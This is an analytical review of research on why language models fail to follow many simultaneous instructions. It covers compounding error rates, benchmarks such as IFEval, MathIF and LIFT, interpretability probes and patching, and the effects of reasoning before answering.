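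A model might score this badly because it drops some conditions when there are too many. Or it might try to meet every condition but have a small chance of failing each one, and these chances add up.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a test has n responses with k conditions each, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if response i meets condition j and 0 if it does not. The two pass rates are:

per-condition pass rate = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

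all-conditions pass rate = (1/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product Πⱼ sᵢⱼ is 1 only if the response meets all its conditions. If each condition has the same chance p of passing, and failing one makes failing another no more likely, the all-conditions rate is pᵏ. In per cent, that gives:

| Per-condition rate | All of 3 | All of 8 | All of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 34 | 6 | 1 |
| 80 | 51 | 17 | 7 |
| 90 | 73 | 43 | 28 |
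| 95 | 86 | 66 | 54 |
| 98 | 94 | 85 | 78 |

With eight conditions, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 98% raises the share of fully correct responses from 43% to 85%. Raising it from 70% to 80% adds only 11 points. So if the per-condition rate rises steadily with model size, the share of fully correct responses stays low for small models and then climbs steeply, as if the larger models had gained a new ability.

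An evaluator can test whether errors merely accumulate by adding conditions to the same task and measuring how often the model meets each one. If they do, this rate should stay level. It falls if the model starts dropping conditions, but also if the conditions make each other harder to meet.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave 216 writing tasks from IFEval between one and ten compatible conditions each. Across ten models, the share of individual conditions met fell only mildly as conditions were added, while the share of responses meeting all of them fell steeply. In one set of results, 57.4% of responses met all conditions when there were five, and 21.3% did when there were ten. If failures were independent, these figures would correspond to per-condition rates of about 89% and 86%, so a three-point drop in the per-condition rate would be enough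 to produce the steep fall as the number of conditions doubled.

A judge model would have missed most of this drop. When GPT-4o, rather than a program, judged the responses, the rates were 81.5% and 65.7%.

### From one condition to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports a larger test with harder conditions. It gives 15 models prompts with one to twelve conditions each, drawn from 36 types, and a program checks whether each condition is met. A typical prompt might ask for a short essay on a topic with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and three required words. A compatibility checker rejects sets of conditions that no response could satisfy.

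Averaged over the models, the per-condition rate with k conditions closely follows

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so each added condition lowers the rate to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight conditions, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve to within 0.2 points on average. Individual models differ a lot, as these per-condition rates show:

| Model | 1 condition | 4 | 8 | 12 |
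|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 |

The all-conditions rate falls much faster. GPT-5.5, the best model, dropped below 50% at seven conditions, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. In the fitted curve, each added condition removes about 31% of the remaining fully correct responses. The curve has no threshold, although Vasileva calls the drop a phase transition.

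Vasileva attributes the collapse to per-condition success rates multiplying together, but this explains only part of it. If GPT-5.5 had met each of the eight conditions as often as it meets a single condition (98.4%), it would have met all eight about 88% of the time. Its actual per-condition rate was 80.2%, which gives 17% by the same calculation. Most of the loss therefore comes from the drop in the per-condition rate.

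### Why the simple product fails

When given eight conditions, the 15 models together met 41% of individual conditions and all eight in 5.7% of responses. If each condition were met independently at the 41% rate, all eight would be met in only 0.08% of responses, about a seventieth of the actual figure.

One reason is that the models differ in ability, and a strong model produces far more fully correct responses than a model with the average rate would. Applying the product rule to each model's own rate and then averaging the results gives about 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5.

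Prompts also differ in difficulty. A model may usually meet all eight conditions in an easy prompt and almost never meet all eight in a hard one. Its average rate of meeting all eight is then higher than the product of its average rates on the individual conditions.

Vasileva found that failing one condition was usually only weakly correlated with failing another. The average correlation across 601 pairs of conditions was 0.067, where 0 means that failing one doesn't change the chance of failing the other and 1 means that the two always fail together. The few high values came mostly from conditions that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails a sentence count and usually also fails a condition that the sentences' first letters spell a word.

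The correlation for each pair is a median across models, though, so it can hide models that behave differently. Over the whole test, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of conditions but met every condition in only 12.4% of prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro met fewer conditions (42.1%) but met every condition in 39.4% of prompts, so its responses tended to meet all of a prompt's conditions or none.

The test's format probably caused much of this. Models had to put the final answer between two tags, and the program scored only the text inside them. If the tags were missing, the program scored the whole output, including any reasoning, and that extra text can violate the word count and several other conditions at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%.

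Most models also had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, which leaves little room for a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Claude 4.7 Opus had a limit of 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro came 14th of 15 on the per-condition rate but had one of the two highest overall scores among the 17 models in *LIFT*, so its figures in the table above don't reliably show how many conditions it can handle.

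### Which conditions fail first

Adding conditions to a prompt lowered the pass rate most for conditions on the structure or order of the text. Each added condition cut their pass rate by about 7% of its single-condition level, twice the drop for conditions on words and letters. The models almost always produced the required number of paragraphs when that was the only condition, but they did so only 40% of the time on average across prompts with any number of conditions. For a ban on one particular word, the rate fell only from 98% to 90%.

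So the models can count paragraphs, but often fail to when they have other conditions to meet. Vasileva's explanation is that a model must track some conditions throughout the response, but can settle others with a single choice. As evidence, she gives partial scores for near misses. On the condition that no word be used twice, responses scored 78.6% on average, but only 28.4% passed. She takes such gaps to mean that models understand a condition but cannot keep to it.

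The partial scores are weak evidence of this, because most words in a short text are different anyway, so a model that ignored the rule would also get a high partial score.

The ban on a letter shows more clearly how responses fail. In 70.6% of the failures in which a model attempted the essay, the forbidden letter first appeared in the opening fifth of the text. Most of the banned letters are fairly common, each appearing about once every 15 to 45 letters in ordinary English, so a model that ignored the ban would break it almost immediately, as most of these responses did. The models obeyed the ban about as often in large sets of conditions as when it was the only condition, so extra conditions did not cause these failures.

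### Planning, correcting and retrying

If failures were random slips, a second attempt would often succeed. Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models:

- **Planning before writing** made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same output limit. A larger output limit did help DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could then handle two more conditions before its all-conditions rate fell below half.
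- **Checking and revising the response** raised the all-conditions rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus.
- **Making five attempts and counting any success** raised the rate by at most 22 to 24 points, depending on the model. Independent attempts would have added 51 to 54.

The models kept failing the same prompts even though their five responses almost always differed from each other, which suggests that many of the failures are systematic. In practice, a user would also need a reliable checker to pick out the successful attempt.

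Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, measured how much checking responses helps a model meet its conditions. With ten conditions per prompt, Llama 3.3 70B met 66% of them. When the model rewrote its response five times and chose the best version itself, the rate rose to 70%. A program that checked the conditions exactly would have chosen versions that met 75%.

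### Whether the conditions get in each other's way

Two conditions can be compatible but still hard to meet together. Elder and colleagues give the example of writing at least 300 words without repeating a word. They call such pairs "soft conflicts" and argue that these explain part of the decline as prompts get longer.

To measure soft conflicts, the team gave the model every pair of conditions from a prompt and counted how often it failed at least one of the two. The conflict score rose from 0.24 for prompts with two conditions to 2.03 for prompts with ten. However, the formula adds up the failures over all pairs and divides by the number of conditions, so the score rises as conditions are added even if no pair is harder to meet. Dividing the score by one less than the number of conditions corrects for this and gives 0.22 to 0.24 at every prompt size. The score also counts a pair as a conflict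 when one of its conditions is hard to meet on its own. Soft conflicts surely exist, but this score doesn't show how much of the decline they cause.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids the problem by using conditions that cannot conflict. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Every rule is equally simple, and a program can determine the correct word at every position. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19.

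More rules therefore make a model less accurate even when the rules don't interfere with each other, at least for this small model from 2024. A model that only just met the 95% standard on each of 37 rules would get a text that used every rule once entirely correct only about 15% of the time, if its errors were independent.

Reminders provide more direct evidence that models lose track of conditions. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which conditions accumulate over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the conditions at the end of the input raised the share that models met by an average of 22.3 points, so the models were evidently able to meet many of the conditions they had been breaking.

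*LIFT*, from October 2026, tests whether distant conditions interfere within a single response. Each prompt asks for a document with a given outline and attaches conditions to individual sections, such as writing one section in German. The evaluators can then keep a section's own conditions constant and add more elsewhere. The added conditions come in steps, from "few" to "numerous", and these are the changes in a section's score per step:

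| Model | Change per step |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | −4.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.5% |

Conditions elsewhere in the document barely affect the strongest models but clearly distract weaker ones. This is good evidence that a long list alone does not make a strong model drop conditions.

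Conditions that apply to the whole response are harder to meet. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the prompts with sections but only 0.71 on prompts where every condition covered the entire text, even though those prompts had far fewer conditions. Almost every model showed such a gap even when both kinds of prompt had ten conditions or fewer. Vasileva's conditions also mostly cover the whole response, which may be one reason her results look so much worse.

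The scores in *LIFT* are probably somewhat too high. A judge model checks the content conditions, and it accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people had rejected.

### Dozens or hundreds of conditions

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which models write a business report containing up to 500 required keywords. With all 500 required, the best of 20 models included 68%. Including any one keyword is easy, so the failures look more like omissions than inability. Models were also more likely to include keywords near the start of the list. The way performance declined as keywords were added was related to model size and reasoning ability. Some reasoning models stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of keywords, then declined quickly.

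The 68% figure is already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a 2026 rerun with newer models that found a tenfold improvement in about a year. The other counts in this section also apply to particular models, the newest of which are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 in *LIFT*, so they don't show the limits of what language models can do.

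Meeting every condition is still much harder than meeting most of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. No other model got above 2% with 80 rules. Writing the rules as a list, a table or plain prose made no difference to this result.

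A rate near zero is not surprising with 80 rules, since a model that followed each one 95% of the time would follow all of them in only 1.7% of essays. But five of the rules were the same in every prompt. They set the first word, the closing sentence, the number of paragraphs and a range for the word count, and banned exclamation marks. Eliav found that when prompts had 80 rules, no essay followed even these five rules perfectly.

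Accumulation cannot explain that, because the number of rules counted stayed the same. The other rules required or banned particular words, so fitting in dozens of required words may have made the essays too long. If so, a soft conflict with the word-count rule alone would be enough to produce the zero.

### What model size adds

Among models of at least 8 billion parameters, size seems to matter little for long lists of conditions. Across Vasileva's whole test, Llama 3.1 met 44.6% of conditions at 70 billion parameters and 46.4% at 405 billion. It met all the conditions at once in 11.6% and 12.4% of cases, respectively. The larger model's lead shrank from 6 points with one condition to 1 point with twelve.

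Qi and colleagues found a similarly small difference between smaller models in the same family. On their agent instructions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 met 53.6% of conditions and the 70-billion-parameter version met 56.3%, while the rate of meeting all conditions rose from 19.9% to 20.9%. By contrast, going from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters removed most of Qwen3.5's failures on single reversals.

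Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a model family trained more heavily to follow conditions might benefit more from size. Both versions of Llama always used the answer tags in Vasileva's test, so the formatting problem does not explain why their scores were so similar.

In *LIFT*, most of the models that lost accuracy to distant conditions were small or low-cost. This seems to give more support to size as an explanation, but these models also differ from the strongest ones in age and training. *LIFT* also shows that training can greatly improve a model's score without making the model larger. After reinforcement learning on prompts similar to the benchmark's, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score rose from 0.42 to 0.82. But it gained less than one point on two outside tests of complex instructions, so most of what it learned was specific to this kind of prompt.

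## Whether models register the conditions they break

When a model labels a glowing hotel review "positive" despite a request for the opposite label, its output doesn't show where the request failed. The request may have had no effect inside the model, or an effect too weak to outweigh the default answer. If small models lack the capacity to handle unusual conditions, we might expect many requests never to register. If learned answers override requests, the requests should register but fail to change the output. Flawed tuning data could lead to either result.

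### Probes, attention and interventions

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Later layers use these activations to compute the answer. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict something about the prompt or the output. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) used one to distinguish instructions for different tasks, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. They took the activations from the end of the instruction, before the model had processed the adjective. On OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the probe was right more than 98% of the time.

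The method worked on the untuned models as well as the tuned ones, so models don't need instruction tuning to distinguish instructions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that tuning instead trains the later layers to use information about the instruction when they process the input.

Researchers can also measure how much attention a model gives to the words of a condition. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head draws information from earlier tokens in proportions that add up to 1. Summing the proportions for the condition's words shows how much of a head's information comes from them, but not what the model does with it.

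Interventions can show cause and effect because researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes. In patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma-2-9B-it towards lowercase text by adding the average difference between its activations with and without a lowercase instruction. Steering without the instruction produced lowercase text in 95.6% of responses, compared with 80.0% for the instruction without steering. The model can therefore write in lowercase more reliably than it does when asked. But this doesn't show what went wrong in the other 20% of responses, because steering might produce lowercase text whether or not the instruction had registered.

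### A forbidden word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) applies these tools to a condition that the user states outright. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers to 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is ___". A second version of each prompt banned the expected word, in this case "Paris". Rana published the study in January 2026, then corrected several errors and reran every experiment. This section uses the corrected figures.

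The pull towards the word, P₀, is the probability that the model's answer starts with that word without the ban. P₁ is the same probability with the ban, so P₀ − P₁ measures how much the ban suppresses the word.

The model broke the ban more often when the pull was stronger. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of them when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The fitted curve is

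P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀)),

which rises from about 5% at P₀ = 0 to 45% at P₀ = 1. The curve fits the averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

The ban worked very differently on prompts with the same pull. For this comparison, a prompt counts as a failure if the forbidden word appears when the model always picks its most probable next token:

| Pull without the ban | Outcome | Prompts | Average drop in the word's probability |
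|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | Success | 465 | 0.90 |
| At least 0.8 | Failure | 438 | 0.19 |
| Below 0.2 | Success | 942 | 0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Failure | 62 | −0.41 |

In the last row, the ban made the word more likely. Some of the gap between successes and failures follows from the definition of failure, which requires the word to be probable under the ban. A word that starts below 0.2 therefore usually has to gain probability to count as a failure. Even so, banning a word made it the model's top answer in dozens of cases.

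Rana's figures divide the 624 failures into three groups:

- In 40%, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. The condition registered and lost.
- In 27%, the ban raised the probability. Mentioning the word seems to have prompted the model to use it. The probability also rose in 13% of successes.
- In 33%, the probability fell by 0.1 or less, as it would if the condition had hardly registered.

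The 33% probably overstates how often the ban had no effect, because the raw scores a model converts into probabilities can change a lot without much changing a probability close to 1. If "Paris" scores 10 points above its only rival, its probability is 99.995%. If the ban cuts that lead to 5 points, the probability is still 99.3%.

To find where the ban takes effect, Rana took 250 prompts and, one layer at a time, copied the activation at the answer position from the run without the ban into the run with it. When the model had obeyed the ban, this patch raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. When the model had broken the ban, the patch lowered that probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. Patching layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect.

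Layer 27 is the model's last layer, so replacing its activation just produces the answer from the run without the ban. The layer 26 result is therefore better evidence that the late layers carry the ban's effect. At layers 24 and 25, successes rose by at most 0.07, perhaps because later layers could still read the ban from earlier in the prompt.

The drop in failures also depends on the sample. Rana took similar numbers of prompts from each level of pull, although most failures occur when the pull is strong. The sample therefore overrepresents the unusual failures in which the ban raised the word's probability.

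The two influences also compete in the last layer. Rana split each layer's contribution to the forbidden word's score between attention and the feed-forward network, which processes each token's activations separately. On strong-pull prompts with the ban, the last layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention subtracted 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, the contributions were almost the same in both groups.

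The ban in this test is harsher than many everyday bans because the forbidden word, such as "Paris", is often the only correct one-word answer.

### Conditions the user never stated

A model can also miss a condition that the user leaves out because it seems obvious. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The researchers also found that a model can get such questions right just by favouring the cautious option, so they compare each question with a version in which the condition doesn't apply.

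A model only has to act on a condition stated in the prompt, but it must infer an unstated prerequisite before it can act on it. Missing an unstated prerequisite is therefore not an instruction-following failure as defined here, but it raises the same question of whether the model internally registers what it fails to act on.

In August 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models on four versions of 100 scenarios. They examined the activations of two of the models, which had these accuracies in per cent:

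| Version of the scenario | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite applies but is unstated | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| Prerequisite does not apply | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| Prerequisite applies and is stated | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Neutral sentence added instead | 69.4 | 69.4 |

Stating the prerequisite raised both models' accuracy by about 18 points. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length lowered accuracy, so the extra text alone didn't help. These models are evidently much better at using a condition when someone states it.

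Li, Krishnan and Padman then trained probes to tell whether the unstated prerequisite applied. The best probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet their outputs correlated only weakly with how strongly the models preferred the correct answer (0.125 and 0.224). They conclude that the models encode the condition but fail to use it.

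The probes alone don't establish that models register the conditions they break, because the versions with and without the prerequisite differ in wording and a probe could learn to detect that difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, probe accuracy was already at least 85% at layer 4, which seems early for the model to have inferred that a car wash requires a car.

The patching results are more informative. The team copied an activation from the version that stated the prerequisite into the version that left it out. In Qwen3-14B, this took the correct answer from about 4 times as probable as the tempting wrong one to about 2,400 times as probable. The patch had only a small effect when the prerequisite didn't apply, so it did not simply force one answer everywhere.

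The patch had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. But stating the prerequisite in the prompt did clearly help this model, so the information must reach its answer by a route the patch missed. The team changed only one layer at the last token and acknowledges that patching several layers might work.

The Qwen3-14B result shows that a stated condition leaves a trace in the activations that can change the answer. But even this result doesn't show that the model had inferred the prerequisite, because the copied activation came from a prompt that stated it.

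### What a successful probe does not prove

Probes can also predict whether a model is about to comply. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on activations recorded before four models wrote their answers. They scored the probes by AUROC, which measures how often a random success ranks above a random failure and is 0.5 for guessing. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of condition, but close to chance on new kinds of condition.

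So the probes had learned something tied to particular kinds of condition, not a general signal that the model would follow an instruction. Steering the activations in the direction associated with success improved compliance only slightly. A follow-up paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that estimates of compliance based on activations were somewhat better than those from other methods, but still inadequate in complex cases.

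A probe that predicts failure doesn't reveal its cause. The probe may be detecting wording or topics that make failure likely, and it can do this whether the model registers the condition but fails to follow it or never registers it at all. A successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract the information from the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

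Probe accuracy should be judged against a suitable baseline. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) uses probes to predict which ingredients a model will leave out of a dish. Always guessing the more common outcome is right 65.0% of the time, but guessing each ingredient's usual outcome is right 77.4% of the time. The probes were only modestly more accurate than the second method. The model's own account of what it would avoid was right 87.8% of the time, more often than any of the probes, so a weak probe result doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

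### Whether models lose attention to the condition

A common explanation for ignored conditions is that the model gives them too little attention. An early version appears in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), which reports that in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the developer's opening instructions fell sharply from one turn of a conversation to the next. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) makes a similar argument about long prompts and multiple instructions, and *When Thinking Fails* (2025) applies the idea to models that write out their reasoning.

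Rana's forbidden-word results do not fit this explanation. On strong-pull prompts, the banned word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, while the words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. The banned word got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this imbalance does not explain the failures. The first version of the study did not make this comparison.

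In another study from January 2026, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, more attention to the conditions was associated with worse answers. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and added five conditions to the prompt, each describing a feature of the model's own solution, such as its method or length. That solution met all five conditions, so the model should have been able to solve the problem again. On maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 96.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 87.2%.

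For seven models, the team measured how often condition words were among the tokens that received the most attention, adjusted for those words' share of the text. At most points in the response, the conditions received more attention in failed answers than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end.

However, "failed" here means that the maths was wrong, not that the model broke a condition. When the conditions were required keywords, eight models met more than 94% of them on average but solved only 84% of the problems. The models had registered the conditions, and this may have made them worse at the maths. A model may also attend to the conditions more often after its solution has gone wrong. Either way, the result counts against the idea that more attention to a condition always improves a response, but it does not explain why models break conditions.

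Artificially increasing attention to an instruction can still help. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) theorizes that a model breaks an instruction when other content in the prompt has more influence on the output. Boosting attention could then strengthen an instruction that the model had registered but that other content outweighed, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model had stopped attending to the instruction. *Spotlight Your Instructions* increases attention only when it falls too low, because too much can spoil the output.

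### What happens as models grow

These studies provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Rana tested a single model. The two models whose internals Li, Krishnan and Padman examined come from different developers, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced how instructions affect later layers only in the 1-billion-parameter models. The studies therefore don't show whether larger models register more conditions or give the same conditions more weight.

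*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) compares four sizes of untuned Qwen3 on requests made by example rather than by instruction. Each prompt contains twelve labelled sentences and one for the model to label, with labels such as "animal" and "food". In half the prompts, the labels are swapped.

The score is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the label that follows the examples is than the other one. With normal labels, the examples and the meaning of the words favour the same answer. With swapped labels, they favour opposite answers. Half the sum of the two scores therefore measures the pull of the examples, and half the difference measures the pull of the words' meaning:

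| Parameters | Pull of the examples | Pull of word meaning | Score with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

When the labels are swapped, the examples pull the smallest model toward one answer about as strongly as the meaning of the words pulls it toward the other. The two effects cancel out, so the model is almost evenly split between the answers, and its output alone could look like guessing. Both effects grow with model size, but the effect of the examples grows faster. At 8 billion parameters, the label that follows the swapped examples is nearly three times as probable as the default.

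Some attention heads reduce the model's default reliance on word meaning. When the researchers disabled heads one at a time, disabling any of these increased that reliance. The sum of these increases rose from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, and the swapped-label score rose with it. But the researchers tested 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the larger ones, so part of the rise may come from testing more heads.

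They also tested an instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model. In this model, at least, tuning made the pull of the request and the pull of the default each about two and a half times as strong, and barely changed the ratio between them.

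## Whether reasoning before answering helps

Two studies from May 2025 found that writing out reasoning before answering often made models follow instructions less, and later results are mixed. If models ignored instructions only because they lacked the ability to follow them, reasoning first should make them comply more often. For example, a model asked to give the opposite of a hotel review's true label could restate the request, work out the true label and then reverse it.

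### Prompting a model to reason and training it to reason

A user can ask any chat model to think step by step before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. This does not change the model's parameters, so any difference in compliance comes from the prompt and the text the model writes in response.

Developers can also train a model to reason, either on long written solutions or with rewards for correct final answers. This changes the tuning data, often by adding a lot of mathematics. If the resulting reasoning model ignores conditions in its instructions, the cause may be the reasoning it writes or the data it trained on.

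Qi and colleagues report IFEval scores that show how much the way a model learns to reason can matter. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model, scored 71.6%, while the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 80.6%. At 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 90.7% against 87.4%.

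The cleanest comparison runs one model, such as Qwen3, with reasoning on and off, though such a model has already trained to reason.

### Step-by-step prompts

*When Thinking Fails* tests 15 models, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. It tests them on IFEval, with loose per-condition scoring, and on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions with conditions that can depend on one another. On ComplexBench, a response that fails one condition also fails any that depend on it.

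According to the paper, a step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench. The published table lists only 13 models, 12 of which lost accuracy on IFEval. The listed models lost an average of about 6 points on IFEval, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters lost 16.

Trained reasoning lowered scores much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval with reasoning off and 90.2% with it on, a difference of about three conditions. DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, scored 85.2%, and its reasoning model, R1, scored 83.3%. On ComplexBench, the scores in each pair differed by less than one point. The team acknowledges that reasoning models may have had other extra training, so these comparisons are not fully controlled.

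The team also read the cases in which a step-by-step prompt or built-in reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with precise wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. In one prompt, a cover letter had to end with an exact phrase and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop after the phrase when it answered directly, but left it out when it reasoned first.

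Reasoning hurt compliance when it focused on content and neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. It also led models to add helpful material that broke a condition, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

Some of the measured harm may come from the scoring. In one example, Claude wrote an Italian haiku without commas, as the prompt required, but the team counted it as a failure because the reasoning before the haiku contained commas. The paper does not give the number of such cases. It also reports 30.9% on IFEval for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without a step-by-step prompt, far below the 71.6% that Qi and colleagues measured. The test set-up therefore has a large effect on these scores.

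### The attention explanation and four remedies

*When Thinking Fails* attributes part of the loss to attention. The team marked the words in each prompt that state a condition, then measured the average attention those words received while the model wrote its final answer. The attention drop is

Δβ = β(without reasoning) − β(with reasoning).

There was a drop in most cases, and in the two small models shown it was larger on average when reasoning had made the response worse.

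Attention to a condition drops partly because a long stretch of reasoning leaves a smaller share of attention for everything before it. The model may also restate the condition in its reasoning and attend to that copy, which the measure doesn't count. The difference between better and worse responses is more informative, but it is only a correlation. Qi and colleagues also found more attention to conditions in failed maths answers.

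The team tried four remedies. They put worked examples in the prompt, had the model review and revise its draft, let the model decide whether to reason, or trained a separate classifier to decide for it. These are some of the IFEval scores in per cent:

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | With examples | With review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
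| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |

The paper recommends the classifier as the most consistent remedy, but the classifier mostly just reduces the harm from reasoning. Of the 13 listed models, 10 scored lower on IFEval with the classifier than with no reasoning. The comparison is slightly inexact because the team tested the classifier on only half the prompts and used the other half to train it.

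Reviewing the draft looks more useful on simple conditions, where it beat answering directly for 7 of the 13 models. But it needs a second pass, and it hurt some small models, such as the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which fell from 49.0% to 34.9%. On ComplexBench, the paper reports that review lowered the accuracy of 10 of 14 models. Letting the model decide worked better there.

### Mathematical problems with conditions

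*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 mathematical problems for testing models trained to reason. The problems range from primary-school exercises to competition questions, and each comes with one to three conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas.

They tested 23 models. Here is a selection, in per cent:

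| Model | All conditions met | Correct without conditions | Correct with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9 | 41.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.9 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 71.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

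Qwen3-14B had the best score of all 23 models, but it met every condition in only about half of its responses. Larger models in the Qwen3 family generally scored higher, with dips at 8 and 32 billion parameters that could partly be chance, given 420 problems and randomly sampled answers. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did slightly better than a 70-billion-parameter model from another family.

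Across the 23 models Fu and colleagues scored, those that solved more math problems without conditions usually also met all the conditions more often, with a correlation of about 0.77. This comparison does not support their conclusion that models that reason more effectively often struggle to comply. The conflict between reasoning and compliance appears when the same model trains further on mathematics or reasons for longer.

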